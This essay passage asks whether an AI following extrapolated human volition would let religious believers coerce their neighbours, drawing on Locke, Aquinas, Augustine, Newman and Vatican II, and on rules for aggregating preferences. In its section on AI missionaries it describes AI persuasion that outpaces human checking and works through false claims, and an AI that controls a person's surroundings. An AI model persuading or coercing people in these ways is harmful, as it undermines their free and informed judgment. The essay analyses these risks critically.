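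Yudkowsky's best reply is that extrapolation has to begin with the person as she is. An AI can ask what you would mean by "wiser" if you knew more and thought faster, then ask the wiser person who results the same question. It can't do this with a nonsense word like "flongy", because asking how you would define it if you were flongier already requires a definition. The AI would start with the woman's respect for revelation and with the ordinary tests she uses to judge whether a manuscript is forged or to dismiss the miracles that her neighbours' religions claim. If she applied those tests evenly, her own scripture might pass or fail, but she would be judging it by her own standard.

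This reply is weaker if she thinks God hides from investigators and reveals himself only to people who already have faith. An AI could then know everything investigation can discover and still miss the truth. Extrapolation would lead people away from a true doctrine, and the promise that believers are "covered" would fail. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that people would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them, and he expects the attempt to fail early and harmlessly if so. But that applies only if humanity as a whole objects, so it does not help a believer whose neighbours trust the machine.

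If the AI extrapolated each person by that person's own standards, the woman might become surer of her revelation and her neighbours surer of their observations, leaving them no closer to agreement. Applying one standard to everyone might produce agreement, but only by assuming what some believers deny. A Forethought essay raises a similar problem about moral reflection, where people must decide which arguments count as persuasive, how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their present views. According to the essay, if nothing outside them fixes these choices, there is little reason to expect people to end up in the same place.

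The argument from fuller knowledge needs a single standard. Its defenders can say that whether hell exists does not depend on anyone's standard, and that an AI must hold some beliefs to act at all. That is a good reason to give the AI the best standard available, but the woman need not agree on which one that is. Even if she did, the standard might give her a small probability of hell rather than a definite answer, and how that affected her wishes would depend on how she treats tiny chances.

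### A believer who refuses correction

The woman may also refuse to let any evidence count against her creed. If she gives it a probability of exactly one, the ordinary rule for updating on evidence will leave it at one whatever she learns. To change her mind, an AI would have to alter how she forms beliefs as well as give her facts.

Yudkowsky would call such a believer muddled if she would still be appalled to learn that she had done harm for nothing. The AI gives muddled opposition less weight when it looks for agreement. A believer whose creed treats doubt as a sin could object that the programmers have labelled one of her virtues a defect.

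In its defence, the test applies to unbelievers too. An atheist who refused to consider that God might exist, but would be indignant to find himself in hell, would be just as muddled. A firm believer who has thought about being wrong, and says she would accept the consequences, does not contradict herself and so passes the test. The test is neutral between doctrines, although people whose religion forbids them to consider that they might be wrong are more likely to fail it.

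Some people would accept only limited reflection. Forethought compares them to politicians, who choose like-minded advisers and ask them how to put their shared outlook into practice, not whether it is mistaken. A believer might similarly want an AI to work out everything that follows from her religion without questioning the religion itself. Even if she agreed to open-ended reflection, she might reject the result. Forethought suspects that many people would see their idealised selves as alien, and that a brief explanation would seldom win them over, any more than it would convince a Sumerian priest of 2500 BC that online privacy matters. If that is right, the real woman may never recognise the corrected wish as her own.

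A safeguard proposed on Arbital would give her another reason for suspicion. The extrapolated selves of the AI project's contributors would vote on whether humanity's volition was too horrible to carry out. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part of a person that would act unilaterally and without concern for others if it had unchecked power. The rationale is that anyone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally cannot complain of being unilaterally excluded. It is unclear whether this would exclude the woman, since she might act without consulting her neighbours' extrapolated wishes, but out of concern for her neighbours. She would also notice that the voters may share none of her beliefs.

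She can fairly say that such rules favour people who are willing to be corrected. But no procedure could satisfy exclusivists of two different faiths if each refused every outcome except their own. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that would give people no motive to fight over the AI, which he could hope for only among people who admit they might be wrong.

### Wishes that outlast the beliefs behind them

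Even a believer who accepts correction may keep the wish that her belief produced, as Fred did. Forethought distinguishes people who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, from people who want some particular thing and happen to think it best. The second kind would still want that thing after learning that something else was better. The man who finds a world united in worship fitting is of this second kind, but the woman could change her aim.

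Attitudes can outlast the conditions that produced them. Forethought recounts that polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until the American federal government put intense pressure on the church to end it. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, though presumably few do so out of fear of the government.

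A defender of the argument can reply that the surviving wish should be weaker. Salvation outweighed everything else because the man believed that eternal torment or bliss was at stake, or that God existed and was owed honour. Once he learns that there is no God, he may still love the sight of a whole town at prayer, but he has lost his reason for ranking it above his neighbours' freedom. He might find that he valued the singing, the gratitude or the company, which people can share without compulsion.

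But he need not give up the ranking just because he has lost a reason for it. If he still puts universal worship first, he is not making a factual mistake that an AI could correct. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation "seeks out the light in human nature", so that kind wishes like Fred's would survive and harsh ones would fade, but he adds, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." If the man's wish survives, only his own scruples or other people's wishes can protect the shrine across the road.

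## The view that reflective believers would not force anyone

The scruples that protect the shrine may come from the man's own religion. Many writers who ranked salvation above every earthly good also held that nobody may force another person into it. If the woman's creed agrees with them, she could be as sure of hell after extrapolation as before and still not want enforcement. But these writers had different reasons, some of which would protect her neighbours much better than others. Equally devout and learned writers defended force, including one who had at first opposed it.

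### Faith that force cannot produce

The philosopher John Locke, in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), held that true religion consists in "the inward and full persuasion of the mind". A ruler can fine people or lock them up, but neither changes what they think is true. In Locke's view, someone who worships in a way he believes to be false moves further from salvation, because he adds hypocrisy and contempt of God to his other sins.

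If Locke is right, forced worship puts souls in more danger. So if saving souls has lexical priority, the woman would refuse enforcement even if it also ended poverty. Locke's argument also gives the man who wants God honoured a reason not to drag his neighbours to church, because their insincerity would insult God again, but it gives him no reason to leave the shrine open.

Locke's argument also depends on the tools that rulers had in 1689. An AI that controlled a person's surroundings might produce full inward persuasion. Mack, in *Locke on Toleration*, presents Locke's second argument as a point about consent. Nobody would rationally authorise a ruler to use force on him in matters of religion, because nobody can blindly leave the choice of his faith to someone else. This argument rules out an AI acting on the woman's wishes for her neighbours. It less clearly rules out an AI acting on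 a neighbour's own extrapolated wishes, since he could be said to have left the choice to a wiser version of himself.

In *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965), the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom, the Catholic bishops gave a reason against forcing faith that would apply to any tool. They professed that the one true religion "subsists in" the Catholic Church, which has a duty to spread it to everyone, but they also declared that every person has a right to be free from religious coercion by individuals, groups or any human power. They wrote that faith is by its nature a free act, and that people can seek God in a way that suits their nature only if they have "psychological freedom" as well as freedom from outside force. An AI that quietly arranged a neighbour's life so that he ended up being baptised would deprive him of psychological freedom even if it left him free from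 outside force.

The bishops extended this right to people who make no effort to look for the truth, so the woman could not claim that such neighbours had forfeited it. They also wrote that a government oversteps its power if it commands or prohibits religious acts. This protects the shrine, but governments may still restrict religious practice for the sake of public order, which includes public morality, and may give one religion special recognition. A Catholic who followed the declaration could ask an AI to grant her church that recognition, but not to close anyone else's place of worship.

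Muslim scholars have long disagreed about the scope of verse 2:256 of the Qur'an, usually translated "There is no compulsion in religion". Some read it as a command that nobody may force another person to accept Islam. Others read it as a statement of fact, much like Locke's, that force cannot change what a person believes in the heart. Classical commentators also recorded narrower readings, including that the verse concerned families in Medina whose children had grown up as Jews, or that it covered only Jews, Christians and others who paid a tax to live under Muslim rule. Some held that later verses about fighting idolaters had cancelled it. Many classical jurists who would not force a Christian to convert still prescribed death for a Muslim who abandoned Islam.

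On the broad readings, a devout Muslim would not want an AI to convert anyone by force, but on the narrow ones she might want it to spare only some of her neighbours. Learning more might not help her decide which reading to accept, because the scholars who disagreed knew the text and its history very well.

### A limit or a quantity

In Romans 3:8, Paul complains that slanderers accuse him of teaching people to do evil so that good may come. Christians have drawn a rule from this that no good result can justify a wrongful act. If forcing a neighbour is wrongful, the rule forbids it no matter how many souls it would save. Paul does not say there whether force is wrongful, and defenders of force denied that it was. But a believer who accepts the rule could put salvation above everything and still refuse to do whatever would save the most people.

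John Henry Newman, an English clergyman who had become a Catholic, gives a famous example of such a ranking. In *The Social State of Catholic Countries*, an 1850 lecture, he answers the charge that Catholic countries are poor and backward. He says the Church would rather save the soul of one bandit than build a hundred railway lines across Italy. It holds that it would be better for the many millions on earth to starve "in extremest agony" than for one soul to commit a single venial, or minor, sin, such as a harmless lie or the theft of a farthing. The Catholic writer Mills (2020), in *It is Better for Sun and Moon to Drop from Heaven*, calls this one of Newman's most notorious lines and wishes it were untrue.

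An AI that took Newman's sentence as an instruction would need to know what to do when one sin would prevent many. Suppose a woman could save her town from famine by telling a lie. If only hunger is at stake, Newman's ranking forbids the lie. Now suppose the famine would also drive a thousand people to cheat one another over food. She should then lie if her aim is to minimise the total amount of sin, but not if she treats the ban on sin as a limit on her own conduct.

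Let s(a) be the number of sins a believer commits by choosing act a, and S(a) the number that everyone commits as a result. A believer who minimises sin picks the act with the lowest S(a), and considers earthly goods only to break ties. A believer who observes a limit first rules out every act for which s(a) is above zero, then chooses among the rest. Both put sin above all earthly goods. But if coercion is a sin, the first believer would coerce one neighbour to prevent two sins elsewhere. The second would refuse whatever the value of V, because she rules the act out before she compares any values.

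Newman's lecture supports both readings. He says the Church's duty is to bring "as many as she can" to salvation, which sounds like a number to maximize. But he also says that Pope Pius would have been secure on his throne if he could have allowed himself to fire on his people, which sounds like a limit on what the Church may do. Yet a throne is an earthly good, so someone who only counted souls might also have refused to fire. Simply minimizing the number of sins would have a consequence Newman certainly did not intend, since the number would be lowest if the human race died out.

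Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, offers a clearer case. He asks whether Christians should baptise Jewish children against their parents' will, and he concludes that they should not, even though he accepts that the children's eternal fate is at stake. One objection is that we must rescue people from danger, and everlasting death is a worse danger than ordinary death. Aquinas replies that nobody should use violence to rescue a man whom a judge has lawfully condemned. Likewise, nobody should break the natural order, which places a child in its parents' care, even to rescue the child from everlasting death. He adds that such children might later let their parents talk them out of the faith, but his argument from justice does not depend on this practical concern.

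A limit on one's own acts may not carry over to an AI, however. Aquinas himself writes that the Church excommunicates an obstinate heretic and hands him to a secular court, which puts him to death. A believer who thought she must not strike her neighbour might likewise be content to let a machine do it. She would not even have to give an order, because the AI would act on what it found in her mind. To represent her correctly, the AI would have to distinguish a wish not to coerce anyone herself from a wish that nobody coerce anyone. The Council's declaration expresses the second, since it forbids coercion by any human power. A believer could still argue that an AI is not a human power, although an AI that exists to carry out human wishes looks very much like one.

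### Leaving the outcome to God

Some believers think it is not up to them to save their neighbours. According to the Council's declaration, Christ left the punishment of unbelief to God, and each person will answer to God for himself. The declaration cites Christ's parable of the wheat and the weeds, in which the farmer lets both grow until the harvest. In a related verse of the Qur'an (10:99), God asks the Prophet whether he would compel people to believe, when God could have made everyone on earth a believer and did not.

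This could mean that human effort makes no difference to who is saved. In that case neither enforcement by an AI nor preaching could improve anyone's prospects, though believers might still preach because God commands it. Or it could mean that people can affect one another's fate but have no authority to do so by force. Locke took this view in *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, where he wrote that God has never given one man the authority to compel another to his religion. This is another limit, and it holds only as long as the believer thinks God has made no exceptions. Someone who came to see the AI as God's chosen instrument could think God had made one.

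Universalism, the belief that God will finally save everyone, changes the stakes. It has been a minority view among Christians since the early centuries. Its defenders often cite the statement in 1 Timothy that God "wills that all men should be saved", which the Council also quotes without drawing their conclusion. A universalist expects everyone to be saved under either liberty or enforcement, so force cannot save the five extra souls.

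But many universalists expect a painful purification after death. If a believer thinks this could last a million years and that early conversion would spare her neighbours from it, she still has a reason to hurry them. Sparing one of them has finite value, but that value may be well above the 180 units at which enforcement prevailed in the earlier example. Universalism therefore removes the infinite stakes but not always the large ones. It reassures her most if she also believes each soul gets only the correction it needs, since forced worship would not shorten that correction.

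### Converts who gave thanks

Augustine, bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, once thought that Christians should fight only with arguments, because force would fill the Church with people pretending to be Catholics. He changed his mind over the Donatists, a North African movement that had separated from the Catholic Church. Emperors had passed laws against them, with penalties including fines and exile. In *Letter 93* (AD 408), Augustine says that fellow bishops who disagreed with him won him over with examples rather than arguments. One example was his home town, which had been entirely Donatist. Its people became Catholic out of fear of the laws, and by the time of the letter they detested their former opinions.

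Converts gave several reasons for being grateful. Some had long meant to join but kept putting it off. Others had believed false rumours about Catholic worship, which they could not check without going inside. Others had never bothered to ask which church was right until they stood to lose something by not asking. Augustine agrees that nobody can be good against his will, but he argues that fear makes people examine what they had ignored, and they then come to believe willingly. He says that frightening people without teaching them would be tyranny. He compares the laws to a friend who ties down a delirious man to keep him from running to his death. The man is furious at the time but thanks his friend when the fever passes.

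This is close to the reasoning behind extrapolation. The delirious man's decision is to run, but his volition is for somebody to stop him, because he would want that if his head were clear. Augustine has a kind of evidence that Yudkowsky lacks, since the people Augustine describes had already changed and approved of the change.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the converts spoke while the laws were still in force, when it would have been dangerous to express regret. People who only pretended to convert, as Augustine had once worried some would, would have given thanks too. A Donatist emperor could probably have collected equally warm thanks from frightened Catholics, and that would not have shown that the Donatists were right. But it is harder to dismiss the converts who told Augustine that they had already agreed with the Catholics and had stayed away because they feared violence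 from other Donatists. For them the law countered one kind of coercion with another, and an opponent of religious laws would have to protect such people in some other way.

Aquinas cited Augustine's letter and drew finer distinctions. In *Whether unbelievers ought to be compelled to the faith*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says that Christians must not compel people who have never accepted the faith, because belief depends on the will, but may use force to stop them from hindering it by blasphemy, persecution or "evil persuasions". He thinks the Church may use bodily force to make heretics and apostates return to the faith, because they once accepted it and are obliged to keep that promise, just as someone who freely takes a vow is obliged to keep it.

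Aquinas goes further in *Whether heretics ought to be tolerated*. He argues that if rulers execute people who forge money, which supports only earthly life, they have more reason to execute people who corrupt the faith, which gives life to the soul. The Church should warn a heretic twice to try to win him back. If he persists, it should consider "the salvation of others". Aquinas quotes Jerome, an earlier theologian, who said that the heretic Arius was a single spark in Alexandria and the whole world burned because nobody put it out.

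Here the number of endangered souls justifies the execution, although Aquinas refused to let the danger to one child's soul justify taking the child from its parents. He could say that this is consistent, because the parents have done no wrong and the heretic has broken a promise. Those of the woman's nine neighbours who had never belonged to her church would be safe from forced baptism, but any who had left it or argued against it in public could still be coerced. The shrine would also be at risk, because Aquinas would tolerate most non-Christian rites only to avoid some greater harm, such as unrest or an obstacle to later conversions. He makes an exception for Jewish worship, which he thinks bears witness to Christianity.

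Goldie notes in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that Locke did not explicitly discuss "compel them to come in", the words from a parable in Luke's Gospel on which both Augustine and Aquinas relied. In 1690 an Anglican clergyman, Jonas Proast, attacked Locke's main argument. Proast agreed that force cannot produce belief directly, but he thought moderate penalties could work "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. If penalties led 20 of the 90 unbelievers in the earlier example to study the creed, and a quarter of those came to accept it, the believers would have their five extra souls, and all five would believe sincerely.

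Locke replied that the penalties would fall on dissenters who had thought hard about religion and spare conformists who had never thought about it. He also argued, notably in *A third letter for toleration* (1692), that rulers cannot know that their own religion is the true one, though they usually believe it is. If ten rulers with ten incompatible faiths each used force to promote his own, at least nine would be driving people into error.

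These replies work well against a seventeenth-century ruler but less well against a very powerful AI, which could tell who had thought about religion and might know which religion, if any, was true. But that knowledge would also weaken Proast's case. He wanted penalties because he could see no other way to make people think. An AI that extrapolates a man's wishes already works out what he would conclude if he thought longer. If he would still reject the creed, penalties would hurt him for nothing. If he would accept it, the AI would only have to get him to hear the argument, and it could surely find a gentler way to do that than a fine.

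### Which side extrapolation would favour

The Catholic Church's history suggests that long reflection leads away from force. According to the introduction *Religious Freedom*, the drafters of the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom received some 600 written interventions and considered more than 2,000 suggested corrections before settling on a sixth text. Arguing at such length and then changing an institution's position looks something like extrapolation. The bishops admitted that Christians had sometimes acted against the spirit of the Gospel, but insisted that the Church had always taught that nobody should be coerced into faith. What Aquinas says about Jews supports that claim better than what he says about heretics.

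However, bishops who lived among liberal democracies, or under governments hostile to religion, also had practical reasons to favour religious liberty. The declaration begins by noting that people increasingly demand freedom from coercion, and it later claims the same freedom for the Church. The bishops' conclusion may be wiser than Aquinas's, or it may be better suited to the twentieth century, much as the Mormon revelation against polygamy suited Mormons who lived under American law.

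Augustine, meanwhile, changed his mind in the other direction because he had learned more. He had opposed force because he thought it made hypocrites, so evidence that it made sincere Catholics removed his objection. A believer who agrees with Locke that force cannot work would be open to the same evidence, and an AI might have plenty of it. A believer who thinks that people have a right to refuse would not be moved, because her objection does not depend on whether force works. Extrapolation is therefore most likely to preserve restraint in believers like her. Those who object only because they think force fails could go either way, depending on what the AI knows about forced conversions.

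Yudkowsky's requirement that people should have "grown up farther together" might make believers less willing to use force. People who have lived and argued with neighbours of other faiths often find it harder to wish them harm. But the effect depends on the terms on which they live together. Augustine's converts had also grown up with their Catholic neighbours, under laws that punished them for disagreeing. If the extrapolation allows such laws, a powerful faith could win by force within it, and the result would look like humanity's shared wish. If it forbids them, people who believe in such laws can complain that their view was ruled out from the start.

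Some believers would object even to contact with unbelievers. Aquinas thought it dangerous to hold public debates about the faith before simple people who had never heard it questioned, and he wanted believers weak in faith kept from close company with unbelievers. A believer who agreed would want to grow up farther together with her own congregation rather than with the whole of humanity.

So the phrase favours the tolerant answer but does not guarantee it. Yudkowsky can reply that any other way of growing up would also favour somebody, and that a believer confident of the truth should not fear discussing it. Aquinas could accept the second point for the learned and deny it for everyone else. An AI that followed him would have to shield billions of people from one another, and most of them would probably not want that.

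### When persuasion stops being free

None of the arguments against force applies to proselytism. If faith must be free, persuasion is the only way to bring people to it, and the Council's declaration treats preaching to all nations as a duty. A reflective believer who gave up enforcement might therefore ask a powerful AI for missionaries. The bishops' one condition is that missionaries should avoid anything with "a hint of coercion" and any persuasion that is "dishonorable or unworthy", especially when they deal with poor or uneducated people.

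Everyone may be in those people's position relative to a very capable AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 typed conversations. In most of them, the persuader tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

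Changing your mind about a tax does not put your family, your friends or your idea of who you are at risk, as changing your religion can, so we cannot use these figures to estimate how many of the woman's neighbours an AI would convert. The experiments are more useful for understanding how such persuasion works. The AI replied almost instantly with messages that averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

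Someone converted in this way might meet Locke's standard for faith, since he is fully and inwardly persuaded. The bishops ask for more, describing faith as a "reasonable and free" submission. It is hard to call a belief reasonable if the person holds it because he heard claims faster than he could check them. One test is whether the missionary could have converted him to a rival religion just as easily. If it could, his conversion reflects the missionary's skill and is almost no evidence of which religion is true. The woman has her own reason to care, because if her neighbours can be converted that easily, the next missionary can persuade them to leave her faith.

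People must also be able to use their right to refuse. Participants in these experiments could end the conversation after the second exchange, and about half of the opponents who talked to an AI were not converted, so refusal was a real possibility. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, which people might want to know before discussing their souls. If a future missionary converted nearly everyone who agreed to listen, the only free choice would be whether to listen, and people would need to know the odds of conversion before making it.

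A believer who wants her neighbours to die in the faith would also need persuasion to last. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. She might therefore ask for an AI that returns every week, or for a companion that stays with each neighbour for life and keeps raising the subject. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. If they did, a companion that a neighbour could not easily dismiss would amount to control of his surroundings, which is a form of enforcement even if every conversation is polite.

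How much access missionaries should have to people who do not want them is partly a matter for bargaining, but the woman's own conscience might settle some of it beforehand. If she treats honesty and patience as limits on how she may save souls, she would accept an AI missionary that says it is a machine, keeps to a human pace, makes only claims it can support and leaves when asked. But if she wants to save as many souls as possible, she would notice that each of these restrictions could mean fewer are saved. In the experiments, slowing the AI to a human pace reduced its effect by 4.2 points, so she could gladly agree to that restriction only if she believed that hurried converts are not really saved.

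## The view that combining everyone's wishes would contain the believers

Suppose that after extrapolation the woman is still sure of hell and has decided that force is permissible. She is one of 10 exclusivists among 100 people, and the AI has to consult the other 90 too. On this view, their refusal would protect them. That depends on the rule for combining wishes, and the rule in Yudkowsky's paper gives a refusal more weight than a request.

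### How the coherence rule treats zealots

Under Yudkowsky's coherence rule, the AI needs little agreement to rule out a small part of the possible futures, but a great deal to steer humanity into a small part. He wants the AI to be conservative about saying yes and to "listen carefully for 'no.'"

In the 100-person example, the 90 strongly oppose enforcement, and their opposition is not muddled. Worlds where everyone practises one faith are also a very small fraction of possible futures, so steering towards one would require overwhelming agreement, and only 10 of the 100 people support this. The rule therefore blocks enforcement. The 90 don't have to agree on an alternative, because the AI would leave religion alone if people didn't agree.

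The distance between people's present and extrapolated wishes also counts against the believers. In the pessimistic argument, extrapolation makes a mild believer extreme, so her wish for enforcement might appear only after long education and argument, while her neighbours already object to enforcement. Yudkowsky wants distance to weaken a request much faster than it weakens a warning. If our remote future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, he thinks the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill our lives with them. By the same reasoning, if our future selves would probably treasure a liturgy, the AI should protect the churches that use it but should not interfere with attendance.

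The believers can object that their wish is far stronger than anyone else's, and strength counts. Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining strength with numbers. If the AI weights support and opposition by strength and subtracts one from the other, a large enough V outweighs the 90, just as it does in plain addition. If strong opposition is a barrier that no amount of support can overcome, V makes no difference. His definition requires that no strong disagreement counter the agreement, which suggests a barrier. But he also says that the variables are quantitative, which suggests that support and opposition are weighed against each other. The neighbours are safe only if there is a barrier or a limit on how much the strength of one person's wish can count.

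Believers can also describe enforcement as prevention. They aren't trying to bring about a world of uniform worship, they might say, but to stop their neighbours from being damned, and stopping things is supposed to take less agreement. This redescription gains them little, because the rule depends on how many futures the AI would rule out. To prevent every death outside the faith, it would have to rule out nearly all of them. The neighbours want to rule out only the few in which somebody forces this faith on them. (Nobody has said how to count possible futures, so a determined believer could dispute the comparison.)

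Smaller requests would have a better chance. Suppose the ten ask the AI only to suppress one blasphemous book. That rules out very little, and most of the 90 may never have heard of the book. The minority would then care strongly and the majority only weakly, which is the case where Yudkowsky lets the minority prevail. The ten might in this way get, one at a time, a long list of prohibitions that they could never have got all at once. The 90 could prevent this if they cared about the freedom to publish as such and not only about the particular book.

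The rule is least reliable when the believers are the majority. Arbital argues that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, since most people would gain little from the cruelty. But if 90 of the 100 were exclusivists, they would think they had much to gain. Arbital concludes that the combination rule alone could not prevent a similar case, in which 90 per cent of people would enjoy absolute power over artificial people so much that their wishes override a strong minority's objection.

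### Rules that a large enough majority could rewrite

Within two days of writing his paper, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused the question of what a pleasant world run by CEV would be like with the question of what initial procedure should determine what humanity wants. He thought the rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly to the pleasant world. They might appear in the initial procedure, but only if they didn't make it too hard to change.

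He worried that a demand for broad agreement would lock in the programmers' mistakes. If changing any rule requires compromise, so does dropping the compromise requirement, and people may never get free of it. He therefore wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the whole procedure. Exclusivists could not win that strongly if they were 10 per cent of people, but they might at 80 per cent. He admits that an 80 per cent bloc could vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, calling this "a real possibility".

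Yudkowsky refuses to build a bill of rights into the AI, though it is the obvious remedy. He argues that an AI can learn that a right is inalienable only from people who see it that way. If most of extrapolated humanity doesn't, he argues, writing the right into the AI gives a minority power over everyone else. He also expects that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He guesses that humanity would add a bill of rights when it replaced the first procedure. Until then, the Last Judge is the neighbours' final protection.

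A questioner replied that he wanted power only over himself. An AI that let each person's volition govern only that person's life would settle the woman's case, because she would have no say over her neighbours. Yudkowsky thinks humanity might end up with such a system but should not begin with one. People living under it would have no way to revise the rules that divide them, whereas people who decide together can still choose to separate. Infants are one reason the rules might need revising. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's volition might turn the child into something else. Religion raises similar questions about boundaries. Aquinas, for example, considered whether anyone but a child's parents may decide on its baptism.

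### Putting people on one scale

Other combination rules are more definite than coherence. Adding raw utilities lets V decide the outcome, so economists and philosophers have looked for ways to put people's utilities on a common scale before adding them. One rule gives each person's worst option a 0 and best option a 1. Another gives everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. A median rule leaves the numbers alone and picks the policy with the higher middle value when the AI lines up all 100. The original example gives these results:

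| Rule | Liberty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Add raw utilities | 1,000 | 50V − 8,000 |
| Rescale each person from 0 to 1, then add | 90 | 10 |
| Give each person a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then add | 80 | −80 |
| Take the median | 10 | −90 |

Every rule except raw addition chooses liberty, however large V is. But with only two policies, rescaling amounts to majority voting, because each person gives a full point to the policy they prefer.

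Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example from Pearce to show that such a vote ignores how much each person has at stake. Four of five kindergarten children would get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another. The fifth has a fatal illness, which only the plan with fewer toys would cure. A vote, 0-to-1 rescaling over the two plans, and the median would all give four children an extra toy each and let the fifth die. The woman would say that her neighbours are choosing toys over lives, and that the AI should not ignore how much is at stake.

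Peitler and Schlag suggest scaling each child's utilities over everything that could conceivably happen, including plans under which that child would die. One toy then takes up a tiny part of each scale and death a large part, so the sick child is cured. They prove that only the sum of 0-to-1 utilities satisfies a few conditions, including consistent social preferences, respect for unanimous wishes and equal treatment of persons. The scale covers either the options on offer or all possible alternatives, depending on what outside information the rule may use.

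In either case, an alternative that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the AI adds a catastrophe as an option alongside liberty and enforcement. It is worth minus 1,990 units to each of the 90 and zero to each believer, and it saves no extra souls. Everyone prefers liberty to it, but adding it lengthens the scale of each of the 90 to 2,000 units, on which enforcement scores 0.95. Each believer still puts enforcement at 1 and, if V is very large, liberty barely above 0. Enforcement therefore wins with 95.5 points to liberty's roughly 90. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out this sensitivity to useless alternatives in 1951.

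*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives another reason to distrust the 0-to-1 rule. Sophie gives 99 per cent credence to a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones, and 1 per cent to an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into permitted and forbidden. The rule treats one lie as being as bad on the absolutist theory as the worst possible outcome is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie even to save her family from a murderer. This happens because most options fall at one end of the absolutist's scale or the other, so almost every decision that matters to the absolutist uses the whole scale.

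The man who objects to the shrine could have the same advantage over his neighbours. Suppose he cares only about whether everyone worships correctly, and enforcement would achieve this. Suppose also that the best and worst earthly lives an AI could give each of the 90 are 10,000 units apart, and that each would lose a hundredth of that range under enforcement. Together they would lose 0.9 points and he would gain a full point, so he alone would outweigh them. Ten women who count souls would not outweigh the 90 if their scales run from none of the 90 saved to all of them. Saving five souls would move each woman an eighteenth of the way up her scale, so the ten would gain only about 0.56 points in total.

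Equalising variance reduces both problems. The article recommends weighting options by how likely they were to arise, as judged before any evidence comes in. If the catastrophe had a weight of one in a thousand, and liberty and enforcement shared the rest equally, the 90 would lose about 113 points under enforcement and the believers would gain about 20. The 0-to-1 rule ignores how unlikely the catastrophe is. But the result of equalising variance depends on those weights. If the AI treated all three options as equally likely, enforcement would win again, because the believers would gain about 21 points and the 90 would lose about 10.

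The article defends equal variance as the best way to give everyone "equal say". It rejects equalising the distance between each person's average and best outcomes, because that rule favours people who see most outcomes as about equally good and a few as terrible, such as someone who fears hell. Equalising the distance between the average and worst outcomes would instead favour someone who sees most outcomes as dull and a few as heavenly. Two believers whose hopes and fears mirror each other would have unequal influence under either rule.

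The woman can complain that every kind of rescaling misrepresents her, since she really does think far more is at stake than her neighbours do. One possible reply is that nobody can compare the strength of different people's wishes, so the AI isn't suppressing any fact. Another is that even if her wish is stronger, it would be unfair to let one person's intensity govern everyone else. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) adds that rescaling stops people from overshadowing others by reporting enormous utilities. That reason matters less when an AI can read utilities from people's minds instead of relying on their reports. The case of the sick child also shows why we shouldn't treat all intensity as unfair influence.

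### A scale with no end

Zero-to-one rescaling needs a best and a worst outcome. If the woman's horror at torment never levels off, there is no worst outcome to mark 0. Peitler and Schlag avoid this problem in their main theorems by assuming a finite number of alternatives. Equalising variance may fail too, because the variance of a person's utilities can be infinite if extreme outcomes don't become unlikely fast enough.

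The AI could instead scale over only the available options, if there were few of them and she gave each a finite value. But it would then be taking something close to a vote again, and would disregard the sick child in the same way. *Statistical normalization methods* shows that rules of this kind can also produce circular results, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A when the AI considers the options two at a time.

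Or the AI could impose a cap and treat all torment beyond, say, a million years as equally bad. This assumes that a million and one years are no worse than a million, which the believer denies. Without a cap, though, her neighbours' lives would count for too little to affect any sum. The AI would be imposing the cap for other people's sake, which is a separate issue from whether a rational person's own concern must have an upper limit. It would also have to justify making everyone's capped scale equally long.

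A high cap would also weaken her other wishes. If salvation takes up nearly all of her scale, little is left for her wish for a quiet street or a cure for her arthritis. The AI would give her almost no say in ordinary matters, while a neighbour with no such concern would have a great deal. She might accept that if she holds that salvation has lexical priority.

### Taking the middle value

Taking the median doesn't require a best or worst outcome. In the example, however much the believers value enforcement, they can't move the middle value of the 100, which belongs to someone who hates enforcement. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the median and the average that drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each policy and averages the rest. If the AI trims 10 per cent from each end, it drops all ten believers' values for enforcement, and liberty wins. With an eleventh believer,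 one believer's value would be left in the average, and enforcement would win once V exceeded 1,580.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) prove general results of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. They consider an agent that gives some credence to each of several moral theories and must combine their verdicts. In their example, a firefighting robot can try to save one collapsed person in the room on the right, or break down a door on the left, with an even chance of finding four people behind it. Going left scores −1 and going right −2 under a utilitarian theory, which has 99 per cent of the robot's credence. Under a duty-based theory, which has the other 1 per cent, the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right. If it uses the median or the 10 per cent trimmed mean instead, it goes left.

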